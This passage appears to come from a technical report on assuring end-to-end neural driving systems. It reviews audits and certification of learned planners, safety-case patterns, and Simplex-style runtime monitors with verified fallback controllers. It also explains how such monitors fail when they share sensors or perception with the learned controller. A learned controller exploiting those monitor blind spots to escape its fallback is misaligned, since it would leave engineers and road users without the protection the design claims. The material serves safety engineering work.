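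Jain and colleagues then wrote a rule-based check that rejects or shortens any path that contradicts a stated fact, which gives an assessor a reason for every intervention. The check raised the planner's benchmark score by 2.4 points. The score was also 2.0 points higher than with a control that changed the same frames without consulting the facts, but this margin is too uncertain to show that the facts themselves helped.

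*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures what a planner relies on by removing one detected object at a time from its input and recording how far the planned path moves. It separately estimates, from the object's position, speed and type, whether the object could physically affect the car. An object that moves the plan a lot but could not affect the car, such as a parked vehicle well away from the route, counts as a spurious influence.

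In an audit of SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner, on recorded drives, relevant road users had 9.5 times as much influence on the plan per object as irrelevant ones. In some frames, though, the most influential irrelevant object moved the plan as far as a relevant one did. Suppressing the irrelevant objects changed the usual error scores by less than 0.1 m, so those scores would not have revealed this influence.

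The audit takes the objects' positions from the system's own perception, so it cannot find a pedestrian whom perception missed, and a distance estimate that has drifted from the true value would distort its results. It also needs a planner that represents objects separately, and a network that maps pixels directly to steering does not do this.

### Proving limits on the whole network's steering

Engineers can write a contract for a network's complete input and output even if the network has no internal interface. The assumption describes a set of images, and the guarantee limits the steering. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, made such a contract precise enough to compute. They trained four small networks in the simulator CARLA to steer a car from one camera at a constant 20 mph, two on a highway and two on an arterial road with tighter bends. For each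 road, they trained one network in clear conditions only and the other in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun.

The assumption comes from pairs of images taken at the same camera position, one clear and one in, for example, fog. Ghalan and colleagues blend each pair:

*x*(*s*) = *x*(clear) + *s* × (*x*(fog) − *x*(clear)), with *s* between 0 and 1

Bound propagation passes the whole range of *s* through the network's layers and returns an interval that contains every steering angle the network could produce from those images. The interval may be wider than necessary, but dividing the range of *s* into 16 parts keeps it reasonably tight.

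The limit on steering comes from the width of the lane. The car has 0.67 m to spare on each side when centred. At speed *v*, a constant steering error δ lasting for a time *T* moves a car with wheelbase *L* sideways by about

*v*²*T*²δ / (2*L*)

With *v* = 8.94 m/s, *L* = 3.0 m and *T* = 1.85 s, a steering error of 0.84 degrees uses up the whole 0.67 m. The method certifies a network if no combination of strengths along the road can shift its average steering more than 0.84 degrees from its steering in clear conditions.

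On the arterial road, the calculation covers 133 camera positions, each with its own value of *s*. Trying ten values at every position would mean testing 10¹³³ combinations, whereas computing the bound takes a few minutes on one graphics processor. The next table compares the verdicts with three simulated laps for each case. It omits clear conditions, where there is no disturbance to bound.

| Road and training images | Fog | Night | Low sun |
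|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Stayed in lane; certified | Left lane; not certified | Left lane; not certified |
| Highway, all conditions | Stayed in lane; certified | Stayed in lane; certified | Stayed in lane; certified |
| Arterial, clear only | Left lane; not certified | Left lane; not certified | Left lane; not certified |
| Arterial, all conditions | Stayed in lane; not certified | Stayed in lane; not certified | Stayed in lane; certified |

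The method's verdicts match the results of the test laps in ten of the twelve cases. In the other two, the method found patterns of fog or darkness that vary from place to place and would push the average steering past the limit. The test laps could not include such patterns because their conditions were the same all along the road.

Two of the ten matches are weaker than they look. On the arterial road, the network trained on clear images left its lane on every lap in fog and in low sun. Those laps used full strength, where its average steering shift was only 0.69 of the limit in fog and 0.37 in low sun, so a check at that strength alone would have certified it. The network failed certification only because the shift exceeded the limit at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 at *s* = 0.41 in fog and 1.87 at *s* = 0.60 in low sun. Ghalan and colleagues say this explains the failures, but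 nobody drove at those strengths. The criterion evidently misses whatever made the car leave its lane at full strength.

Averaging over the whole road is a likely cause, because errors to the left cancel errors to the right and a short error barely changes the average. The camera positions are 1.6 seconds apart, and a steering error of five times the limit lasting that long would move the car about 2.5 m sideways but use less than 4 per cent of the permitted average. Ghalan and colleagues first tried judging each network by its worst single image, but this rejected networks that drove well. Limiting the error over every stretch of about two seconds might work better, but would need more closely spaced images.

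The criterion also does not count errors the network makes in clear conditions. The arterial network trained on all conditions was up to 0.40 m off centre in clear weather, and it used the entire 0.67 m in low sun, a condition for which the method certified it.

The blended images also may not resemble real intermediate conditions. Suppose dense fog lets through 1 per cent of the light from a distant lane marking. Fog of half the density would let through 10 per cent, but an equal blend of the foggy and clear images keeps about 50 per cent. Engineers would have to drive in simulated fog of intermediate density to find out whether the predicted failures are real.

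Ghalan and colleagues fitted *T* on the highway, using the steering shift at which the car began to leave the lane, so the highway results are not a fully independent test. They reused that value on the arterial road. The intervals are mathematically sound, and the method can search far more conditions than test driving can, but a certificate doesn't yet prove that the car stays in its lane.

### Evidence from simulation and the road

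Assessors can also judge the complete system by how it drives, but the result depends heavily on the test. In an open-loop test, a planner receives recorded images and testers compare its plan with what the human driver did. The plan never affects the next image, so the test cannot show how the system recovers from its own mistakes. Among Look's planners, the one that did best in one open-loop comparison scored 34.9 in HUGSIM, well below the 41.8 that his best planner scored there.

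Even the definition of a collision can change the ranking. That same open-loop winner had a lower collision rate than UniAD's planner on one measure (0.14 against 0.53 per cent) but a higher rate on another (0.75 against 0.28 per cent). Look traces most of the collisions on the second measure to two scenes where a coarse calculation puts the stationary car's outline in the wrong place. HUGSIM also has gaps, since it inserts only cars and does not penalise driving in the oncoming lane. A safety case that cites a simulated score therefore also needs to justify the scoring method.

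Driving on real roads involves hazards that a simulator's designers left out. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports more than 100 million driverless miles, with less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. By August 2026 the total exceeded 200 million miles, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

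This is strong evidence about serious injuries, but deaths are much rarer. Ghalan and colleagues cite a rate of one fatal accident per 662 million km on an interstate. Under the 3/*n* rule, showing that a car does at least as well would take about 2 billion km without a fatal accident, and 200 million miles is 320 million km. (City streets have a different rate, so this comparison is only approximate.)

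The record also covers the whole service, including its lidar, maps and onboard checks, so it does not measure how safe the network would be without them. It spans more than one version of the network because Waymo keeps retraining its models, and each new version needs its own approval. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes a steering committee and a safety board that help keep the remaining risk within targets set in advance.

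### Building a safety case without component contracts

A safety case for an end-to-end system can divide the argument by driving situation. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) does this for SimLingo, a vision-language-action (VLA) model that takes camera images and instructions in ordinary language and produces driving actions with a written commentary. The instructions create a hazard that other self-driving cars don't have, because a passenger could tell the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it.

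Yu and colleagues combined five functions of the system with nine situations, such as overtaking, reversing and crossing an intersection, and asked what could go wrong in each combination. They also listed "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a harmless instruction, because a car that refused every instruction would never reach its destination. From this analysis they wrote two reusable argument patterns, one to support the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions and the other to support the claim that it accepts suitable ones. They used both to build part of a safety case for SimLingo in CARLA.

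The logic is valid if the situations together cover the ODD and the car is safe in each. These nine are all manoeuvres by the car, so a reviewer would also want situations that other people create, such as a child running into the road. The claims also need numbers, because the statement that SimLingo "is able to reject dangerous instructions" would be true even if it rejected only one in ten.

Dividing the assurance case by situation doesn't let developers go back to re-verifying one part alone after a change, because every claim depends on the same weights. If they retrain SimLingo to overtake better, they also have to repeat the tests for reversing.

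*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) divides the argument by development activity instead. One co-author works for Wayve, a British company whose AV2.0 system uses a single network for the whole driving task. The paper's template follows Assurance 2.0, a method that requires developers to record possible counterarguments, called defeaters, and either answer them or accept the remaining risk.

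The template splits a vehicle's life into requirements, testing and operation, and divides these into fifteen activities. For each activity, the developers have to justify the people, tools, methods, materials and organisational environment, and show that they have checked the evidence for each of these five factors. This makes ten subcases per activity and at least 150 in total, which Chen and colleagues record in spreadsheets.

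They completed three of the fifteen spreadsheets for AV2.0. The requirements spreadsheet calls for approved documents and a quality score for the training data. The one on testing staff relies on CVs and reports confirming that each person is qualified, and the one on operation lists methods for monitoring, investigating incidents and managing changes. None of this evidence concerns how well AV2.0 drives, though the remaining spreadsheets could include test results. The sample spreadsheet also has no column for defeaters.

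The template is useful for finding neglected work, such as an activity with no qualified person assigned to it. But its top-level argument replaces "the vehicle is acceptably safe" with "the vehicle meets all its requirements", and adds a supporting claim that the requirements are complete and correct. For a network that learned to drive from examples, that claim is the hardest part of the safety case, and an audit of the requirements documents cannot establish it.

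### What engineers gain and lose without interfaces

Defenders of end-to-end training argue that interfaces designed by people discard information. An object detector typically passes on a box and a label such as "pedestrian". Kapse points out in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) that this omits context later stages might need. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead. If the lane beside it is physically clear, a planner given only boxes and free space would drive past, but a sensible driver would turn around. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) that joint training lets the network learn intermediate representations suited to the whole driving task.

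Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GGDriver*, provide some evidence that compressed scene descriptions lose information useful for planning. They took three planners that judged possible paths from such descriptions and let them also use detailed image features along each path, which improved planning scores for all three. The compressed descriptions were themselves learned, so joint training doesn't prevent the loss. The remedy was to pass more information between stages, which a system with named modules can also do.

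Benchmark results are mixed on whether conventional planners or learned systems drive better. In HUGSIM, Look's best conventional planner beat several learned systems on the same 436 scenarios, but a newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 to the planner's 41.8.

The defenders also argue that safety is a property of the whole vehicle, and they are right that good components are not enough. In the braking example, every supplier had kept its contract, but the car still hit an obstacle because two teams disagreed about what time a distance referred to. This is a good reason to test the whole car, but engineers found the cause by looking at the signal between the components.

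Critics say that end-to-end training loses this kind of diagnosis and the ability to change one part and re-verify only that part. Nebot and Berrio Perez, who favour the end-to-end approach, accept that modular designs are easier to debug and that engineers can replace their components independently. Look's experiment partly supports the critics. He could assign 31 crashes to the planner only because UniAD has an interface where he could substitute another planner. Another 131 crashes remained unresolved, which shows that an interface is not enough without a contract and a record of the true positions.

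The evidence on re-verification is more one-sided. The steering bounds and the test results for individual driving situations each apply to only one set of weights. Developers can keep some of the benefit of modules by freezing every stage except the one they want to improve, but they then lose some of the freedom that joint training was meant to provide.

Waymo's vice president of onboard software told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at the scale it operates. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that the standards Waymo wants also favour Waymo, which has a long head start in testing. The article gives no crash rates for the systems Waymo rejected, so outsiders cannot check the comparison.

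In practice, the two sides are closer than this suggests. Waymo also trains its model end to end, but makes it output objects and road features as well. A separate onboard layer checks each planned path before the car follows it. Wayve's chief executive says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that the company needs an end-to-end architecture that still supports "a robust behavioral safety case". The journalist Shirouzu reports that Wayve's system produces a safety map of the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths.

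A checking layer can use these readable outputs, but they came from the same training as the driving. If retraining makes the network output 80 m for an actual distance of 40 m, a check that relies on that output will approve a path that ends in a collision. Developers therefore have to compare the outputs with known distances after every retraining, or give the checking layer its own sensor.

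## Designing a Simplex fallback around an unverified controller

When a checking layer rejects an unsafe path, the car needs an alternative. In a Simplex architecture, a monitor passes control to a second controller, simple enough for engineers to verify, before the unverified controller can make an accident unavoidable. Engineers can then prove the system safe without knowing how the unverified controller works. This suits learned components, although Simplex was designed for a different problem.

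### From factory upgrades to learned controllers

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted factories and armed forces to be able to upgrade control software while it was running. Their paper, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describes a factory that never adopted a successful process improvement because the technician who wrote the control code had left and the last attempt to change it had stopped production.

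Redundant computers did not solve this problem. If three computers control a machine by majority vote and engineers upgrade only one, the other two outvote it, so even an excellent upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new program has a bug, the two faulty computers outvote the third. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox. They proposed letting controllers issue different commands as long as each keeps the plant (the machine under control) within its requirements, with a trusted safety controller ready to take over from a new one.

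To demonstrate the idea, they used a personal computer to balance an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to insert bugs into the control software as it ran. They report that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it. *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process that deposits thin films.

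Sha later extended the principle to any component too complex to verify. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a complicated fast one. They can run the fast program under a time limit, allow it only to rearrange the items, and then check that the result is in order. If it finishes late or gets the order wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the answer is always correct and usually arrives quickly.

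A controller's command often has no correct answer to check against. Sha's solution is to check the state that the command would lead to, and reject the command if the simple controller could not recover from that state. A Simplex system therefore has four parts:

- The **advanced controller** does the job well, but nobody has verified it.
- The **baseline controller** is simple and verified, and may do little more than keep the system safe.
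- The **monitor** predicts where the advanced controller's next command would lead.
- The **switch** sends one controller's command to the plant.

### The safety argument

Let *x* be the state of the plant, *u* a command, and *F*(*x*, *u*) the state one time step later. The recoverable set *R* has to meet two conditions:

- *R* contains no unsafe states.
- If the baseline controller acts in any state in *R*, the next state is also in *R*.

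The monitor passes on the advanced controller's command only if *F*(*x*, *u*) is in *R*. Otherwise the switch sends the baseline controller's command.

Suppose the system starts in *R*. If it executes the advanced command, the monitor has already checked that the next state is in *R*. If it executes the baseline command, the second condition guarantees that the next state is in *R*. By induction, the system never leaves *R*, so it never becomes unsafe. The argument doesn't depend on how the advanced controller chooses its commands, so that controller can be a neural network, a person or a random number generator.

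*R* is usually smaller than the set of currently safe states. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to switch to the baseline controller while the next state would still be recoverable.

### A car facing a wall

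Engineers should first ask whether they need an advanced controller. Hobbs and colleagues advise against a fallback when a simple controller can meet the requirements, because the extra parts add cost and can fail.

Suppose a car that needs a fallback is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall, and its advanced controller may accelerate at up to 3 m/s². The engineers first model the plant, here using only the distance *d* to the wall and the speed *v*. They then choose a baseline controller that brakes at *b* = 8 m/s² until the car stops.

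The recoverable set contains every state in which the car can stop in time, so *d* must be greater than *v*²/(2*b*), which is 25 m at 20 m/s. During braking, the distance to the wall and the remaining stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so a car that starts in this set stays in it.

The monitor makes a decision every τ = 0.1 s. If it lets the car accelerate at *a* = 3 m/s² for one more step, the car travels 2.015 m and reaches 20.3 m/s. It must still be able to stop after that, so the monitor can allow the command only if

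*d* > *v*τ + *a*τ²/2 + (*v* + *a*τ)²/(2*b*) = 2.015 + 25.756 = 27.77 m

The monitor must therefore switch if the distance is below about 27.8 m.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, list several ways to set such a rule. The simplest assumes the worst possible command at every step, which for this car gives 27.8 m. A monitor that simulates the actual command can often wait longer:

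| Proposed command | The monitor must switch below |
|---|---|
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 27.8 m |
| Hold speed | 27.0 m |
| Brake at 3 m/s² | 26.2 m |

The worst-case rule also needs something to enforce the 3 m/s² limit, such as a verified limiter between the advanced controller and the motor. Otherwise the proof depends on the unverified controller staying within that limit.

If each distance reading may be wrong by up to 2 m, a reading of 29.8 m could mean a true distance of 27.8 m, so the monitor has to switch at 29.8 m. If that reading is instead 2 m too short, the car brakes when the wall is still 31.8 m away. Another method that Phan and colleagues list is to compute the set of all states the car might be in after the next step and require every one to be recoverable.

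The timing assumptions matter as much as the sensing error. If the monitor allows an acceleration at 27.8 m and then misses one cycle, the car accelerates for 0.2 s and hits the wall at 6.7 m/s. The calculation also assumes that the brakes act immediately. If they take half a second, as in the earlier contract for the brake controller, the car travels another 10.2 m and the threshold rises to 37.9 m, or 39.9 m with the sensing error.

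The model can also become wrong. On a wet road where the brakes achieve only 5 m/s², a car that switches at 27.8 m hits the wall at about 11 m/s, even though the monitor and the baseline controller worked as designed. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that the original design may fail when physical damage changes how the plant behaves, and their architecture addresses physical and software failures together.

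A gentler baseline controller would be more comfortable but would have to take over sooner. At 4 m/s², the threshold rises from 27.8 m to 53.5 m. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) criticises existing methods of designing baseline controllers for setting no deadline for the correction and for not maximising the safe operating region.

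### Finding the recoverable set of a harder system

Few systems have a stopping distance that an engineer can work out by hand. A common alternative is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state an energy-like number that falls while the baseline controller acts. If every state with a value of at most 1 is safe, those states form a recoverable set, because the baseline controller keeps the value from rising past 1.

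Hobbs and colleagues give an example that amounts to a mass on a spring. Its position *x* and speed *v* must both stay between −1 and 1, and the baseline controller applies an acceleration of −*x* − *v*. Their Lyapunov function is

*V* = 1.2*x*² + 0.2*xv* + 1.1*v*²

The time derivative of *V* is −0.2*x*² − 2*v*², which is negative everywhere except at rest in the centre. The states with *V* ≤ 1 form an ellipse that covers about 69 per cent of the permitted square. Only some of the excluded states are unsafe. At *x* = 0.95 and *v* = −0.1, the mass is moving back towards the centre and would stay within its limits, but *V* is 1.07, so the monitor would intervene unnecessarily.

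This calculation also has to account for the actuators' limits. The example limits acceleration to 1, but the baseline controller commands 1.26 at *x* = 0.60 and *v* = 0.66, which is inside the ellipse, although Hobbs and colleagues say it never exceeds the limit. *V* still falls if the acceleration is capped at 1, so the recoverable set is valid here, but a weaker actuator could make the same calculation wrong.

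A barrier certificate, a related tool, is a function whose boundary separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (Smolka and Stoller, 2022) uses one to prove the baseline controller safe, then derives the switching condition from it automatically. Software can search for Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates, but the search becomes difficult when the plant has many variables, and the resulting safe set may be much smaller than the true one.

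The monitor can avoid this search by simulating the baseline controller from the predicted next state. If the simulated path stays safe and ends somewhere the system can remain indefinitely, the next state is recoverable. A car can end at rest, an aeroplane circling at a safe height, and a spacecraft in a safe orbit. Engineers therefore have to verify only the small set of final states in advance.

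A longer simulation gives modelling errors more time to grow. A simulation also checks separate instants, so it can miss a collision between them. A drone flying at 20 m/s moves 2 m between checkpoints 0.1 s apart, so it could pass through a fence in the simulation without the monitor detecting a collision. Engineers can use closer checkpoints or add a margin around each obstacle.

### Giving control back

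According to Phan and colleagues, the original Simplex left the advanced controller disabled until a person re-enabled it. That is safe, but a delivery robot that stopped for one obstacle would need a technician before it could continue.

The opposite choice is to return control as soon as the advanced controller's command passes the check. At 27.7 m from the wall, the car would brake hard for a tenth of a second. Another step of acceleration would then pass the check, after which the car would have to brake again. The car would remain safe, but the repeated switching would be uncomfortable for passengers and wear the brakes. Engineers therefore usually make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away.

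Phan and colleagues tried this in simulation on a small rover that drives between obstacles. The rover needs 0.2 m to stop from its top speed of 0.8 m/s. It must also keep a clearance of 0.2 m, and a further 0.01 m allows for gaps between its sensors. The baseline controller therefore takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle closer than 0.41 m. The unverified controller regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, so the rover can drive for several steps before the monitor has to intervene again.

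### Retraining during a fallback

Returning control to the advanced controller makes more sense if it has improved in the meantime. In Neural Simplex, the neural network keeps proposing commands while the baseline controller is in control, but the plant never carries them out. A simulator predicts the effect of each proposal, and a training program updates the network, with a large penalty for proposals that would have taken the plant out of the recoverable set.

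Phan and colleagues compared penalizing a network for dangerous commands with a common method in which the training program receives only the safe replacement command. They trained networks both ways to balance a pendulum and tested each on 1,000 starting positions. The networks trained on safe replacements produced an unrecoverable command in every run, while those trained with penalties never did. Apparently, a network that is never penalized for a dangerous command may not learn to avoid it, so using a fallback during training can leave the network dependent on that fallback.

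The rover needed its baseline controller in 456 of 10,000 simulated journeys, which produced about 71,000 updates to the network. Phan and colleagues then tested the network by itself on 1,000 journeys. The number in which it would have triggered a switch fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Ordinary training on three million more samples improved the network less. However, training and testing used the same twelve obstacles, and the network still needs its monitor because it made a dangerous move in 8 of the 1,000 journeys.

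Their other case is an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with diabetes. Its baseline controller simply turns off the pump, because a controller cannot remove insulin that it has already given. A deliberately under-trained network led to an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. (Phan and colleagues report 61 updates, but the network triggered the fallback in 250 runs, each of which should have produced at least one.)

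The artificial pancreas is meant to keep blood glucose between 4 and 11 mmol/L, but the recoverable set excludes only states that lead to glucose below 4. Turning off the pump cannot prevent high glucose after a meal, so the proof covers only the lower limit, and keeping glucose below 11 still depends on the network.

The proof that the monitor keeps the system in the recoverable set doesn't depend on the network's weights, so the proof remains valid after each update. Regulators may still forbid retraining in service, as EASA's proposed rules would for safety-related aviation systems.

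### Using a baseline controller that nobody has verified

Some good baseline controllers are themselves too complex to verify. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) introduces Black-Box Simplex, which does not require a prior proof of the baseline controller. Instead, the monitor keeps a stored sequence of commands that it has already checked. At each step:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command, and the monitor predicts the next state.
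2. The baseline controller proposes a sequence of commands starting from that state.
3. The monitor simulates the sequence and checks that it is safe throughout and ends somewhere safe to remain.
4. If the sequence passes, the system carries out the advanced command and stores the new sequence. If it fails, the system carries out the next command in the old sequence.

Suppose the car is 40 m from the wall and has stored a sequence that brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops. The advanced controller proposes to accelerate, and a faulty baseline controller proposes to follow this with braking at only 4 m/s². Stopping would then take more than 50 m, so the simulated car hits the wall and the monitor rejects both proposals. The stored sequence still works because the monitor checked it from the state the car is now in. If the system starts with a safe plan, it always has one, so a poor baseline controller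 makes it use the stored sequence more often but does not make it unsafe.

The paper tests the design in simulation. In groups of 7 and 12 robots, the baseline controller used model-predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead. Neural networks controlled groups of 3, 4 and 15 F-16 aircraft. The monitor prevented collisions even though the controllers sometimes proposed unsafe commands.

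Black-Box Simplex moves the proof from design time to run time, so the monitor must finish its simulation before each decision. The number of aircraft pairs whose separation it must check at every simulated point grows from three for three aircraft to 105 for fifteen. The guarantee also depends on the plant model. If the model allows tighter turns than the real aircraft can make, the monitor can approve a sequence that the aircraft cannot fly.

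### Adjusting commands instead of switching

Simplex sends either the advanced command or the baseline command. A safety filter can instead send the permitted command closest to the one the advanced controller proposed.

For the car, let *h* be the spare distance, *d* − *v*²/(2*b*). The filter lets *h* shrink by no more than a fixed fraction γ of its value per second, so the car approaches the limit gradually and never crosses it. With an acceleration of *u*, *h* changes at a rate of −*v*(1 + *u*/*b*), so the filter requires

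*u* ≤ *b*(γ*h*/*v* − 1)

The table compares the two methods for an advanced controller that always commands 3 m/s². Each row is a separate case with the car at 20 m/s, and γ is 1 per second.

| Distance to wall | Simplex | Safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | Accelerate at 3 m/s² | Accelerate at 3 m/s² |
| 45 m | Accelerate at 3 m/s² | Hold speed |
| 35 m | Accelerate at 3 m/s² | Brake at 4 m/s² |
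| 27 m | Brake at 8 m/s² | Brake at 7.2 m/s² |

Hobbs and colleagues call such filters "minimally invasive" because each one changes the command by the smallest amount that satisfies the rule. But the filter starts to intervene 52.5 m from the wall, almost twice as far away as Simplex does. Raising γ to 5 delays the intervention until 30.5 m from the wall and makes the braking more abrupt.

A filter of this kind doesn't require a separate baseline controller, but it does need a set of states in which some permitted command always keeps the car safe. It must also solve an optimisation problem at each step. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a baseline controller for cases where the filter finds no solution, so in practice the design may still include one.

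The Robotarium is a laboratory where people run their own programs on a group of small robots over the internet. Its operators cannot verify every visitor's code, so they use a filter to prevent collisions. The filter lets experiments proceed almost as their authors intended, with less disruption than switching to a baseline controller would cause.

### A fallback in service on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) began flying on American F-16 fighters in autumn 2014. Its advanced controller is the pilot. The baseline controller rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The monitor repeatedly predicts the path of that manoeuvre, compares it with a digital map of the terrain, and takes control if the path would come too close to the ground.

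In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of almost 9 g over Arizona. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then took over and completed the recovery less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This rescue shows that the mechanism can work, but a single case is not enough to estimate how often such fallbacks succeed.

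The hardest design question was when the system should act. A pilot who flies low on purpose will switch off a system that keeps interrupting. Developers measured the time available, which is zero if the recovery would just scrape the ground and rises as the system acts earlier. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The developers used the results to decide that a recovery with less than 1.5 seconds available would not count as a nuisance.

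An F-16 diving at 60 degrees and 400 knots loses about 180 m of height every second, so a 1.5-second window leaves only about 270 m. The errors in the terrain map, the aircraft's measured position and the predicted manoeuvre must all fit within that height.

Hobbs and colleagues list the top requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because a fallback with authority over the controls can itself cause an accident. If a failed navigation system wrongly indicated that the aircraft was upside down, an automatic recovery could fly it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore does not act if a subsystem it depends on has failed. It also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre. These exceptions prevent harmful activations, but Auto GCAS does not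 protect the pilot while any of them applies.

### The aviation standard for fallbacks

ASTM International published F3269, a standard practice for unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions, in 2017. The first edition follows the Simplex pattern, and the second, from 2021, also allows other designs, such as filters. Hobbs and colleagues see the standard as a near-term route to certification for controllers that cannot meet conventional rules, because developers can focus verification on the monitor, the switching logic and the baseline controller.

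F3269 also describes systems with several recovery functions, such as avoiding the ground, other aircraft and forbidden airspace. Each function may be correct by itself and still conflict with another. Suppose a drone is descending towards a hill beside a no-fly zone, and the only manoeuvre that clears the hill enters the zone. A switch that deals with the most urgent threat first will save the drone but send it into the no-fly zone. A single integrated function might have turned away earlier, but it costs more to develop and is harder to verify. Hobbs and colleagues call the choice between these designs an open research question.

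### How the trace changes

Aircraft makers already let less trusted software command more trusted software. Sha describes a flight-guidance system that meets only Level C but steers a Level A autopilot. On the Boeing 777, the normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for the aircraft, while the secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in states that the secondary controller can handle.

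A Simplex design changes which parts carry the safety requirement. For the car, engineers could divide the requirement to stop before the wall like this:

| Part | Requirement | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Distance sensor | Each reading is within 2 m of the true distance | Comparison with known distances |
| Monitor and switch | Every 0.1 s, pass on the advanced command only if the car could still stop after it | Proof of the rule, then a full trace to code and tests |
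| Baseline controller | Command full braking until the car stops | Full trace to code and tests |
| Brakes | Decelerate at 8 m/s² or more on a dry road | Track tests |
| Computer platform | Run the monitor and baseline controller on time, whatever the advanced controller does | Timing analysis and fault injection |
| Advanced controller | Drive smoothly and quickly, and rarely trigger the monitor | Driving tests |

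Only the last row concerns the learned component, and it contains no safety requirement. If the network drives badly, the monitor brakes too often and the journey takes longer. The monitor's rule fits in a few lines of code, which a reviewer can compare with the inequality. A tester can check that the monitor rejects an acceleration at 27.7 m and allows it at 27.9 m (before the allowance for sensing error). Structural coverage is meaningful again for the parts that implement the safety requirement.

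Under ISO 26262, engineers could decompose an ASIL D requirement into an ASIL D requirement for the fallback and a QM requirement for the network. This depends on the fallback being independent of the network, and Sha lists three properties that engineers have to verify. Faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple part, the simple part must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the design is meant to tolerate. Sha and colleagues had already recognized that a faulty program could use up the processor's time, and one of their remedies was to give the safety controller a higher priority.

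The contract check is also simpler. Under the assume-guarantee rule, the monitor, baseline controller and car together satisfy the safety property if the sensor stays within its 2 m bound. The advanced controller needs no contract beyond a limit on its commands, so engineers can retrain the network without repeating the safety proof, though they have to repeat the driving tests. Hobbs and colleagues add that a fallback should increase confidence in a system, and that developers should still have some confidence in the primary controller.

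The fallback adds a new hazard, because a car that brakes at 8 m/s² for no reason on a motorway may be hit from behind. Engineers therefore need a separate requirement that limits false activations, with its own trace to the sensor and monitor. This requirement can conflict with the original one, because a wider safety margin prevents more collisions with the wall but also causes more unnecessary braking.

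Whether the learned part is free of safety requirements depends on the distance sensor. If the distance comes from a learned detector, the 2 m bound is a safety requirement on that detector, and its trace breaks inside the network as before. For a solid wall, a separate radar or lidar avoids this problem.

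## Judging whether a fallback carries the safety claim

The Simplex proof shows that a vehicle stays safe if the monitor has correct measurements, the baseline controller can recover, the model of the vehicle is accurate and the computer is fast enough. An assessor has to check these conditions on the real vehicle. The assessor also needs to know how often the fallback interferes with normal driving, and whether the learned controller can interfere with the fallback.

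### Does the monitor have its own measurements?

Suppose a learned detector misses a pedestrian, and the monitor uses that detector's output to calculate the free distance ahead. The monitor finds the road clear and passes on every command, so the verified brake controller never acts. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in systems that convert sensor data into a list of objects for other software to reason about. If the list omits a pedestrian, the reasoning can be formally correct but based on a scene that doesn't match the real one.

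In the recordings of such an accident, the monitor's estimate of the distance to the nearest obstacle stays large until impact. Engineers can find the problem earlier by driving towards a dummy on a test track and deleting the dummy from the detector's output. If the car still brakes, the monitor has another source of information. If it doesn't, the safety requirement depends on the detector, and the engineers need a perception contract for it.

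Like redundant hardware channels, two sensors protect the car only if they don't fail together. A parked van can hide half of a pedestrian from the camera and mask the pedestrian's radar echo, so both sensors may miss the same person.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a rover that a small neural network drives along a corridor. Their monitor has no learned perception. It uses a lidar instead of the camera, measuring distances directly with a laser. But the network steers by the same lidar distances, so both would miss a glass door that the laser passes through.

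### Is there a safe state to fall back to?

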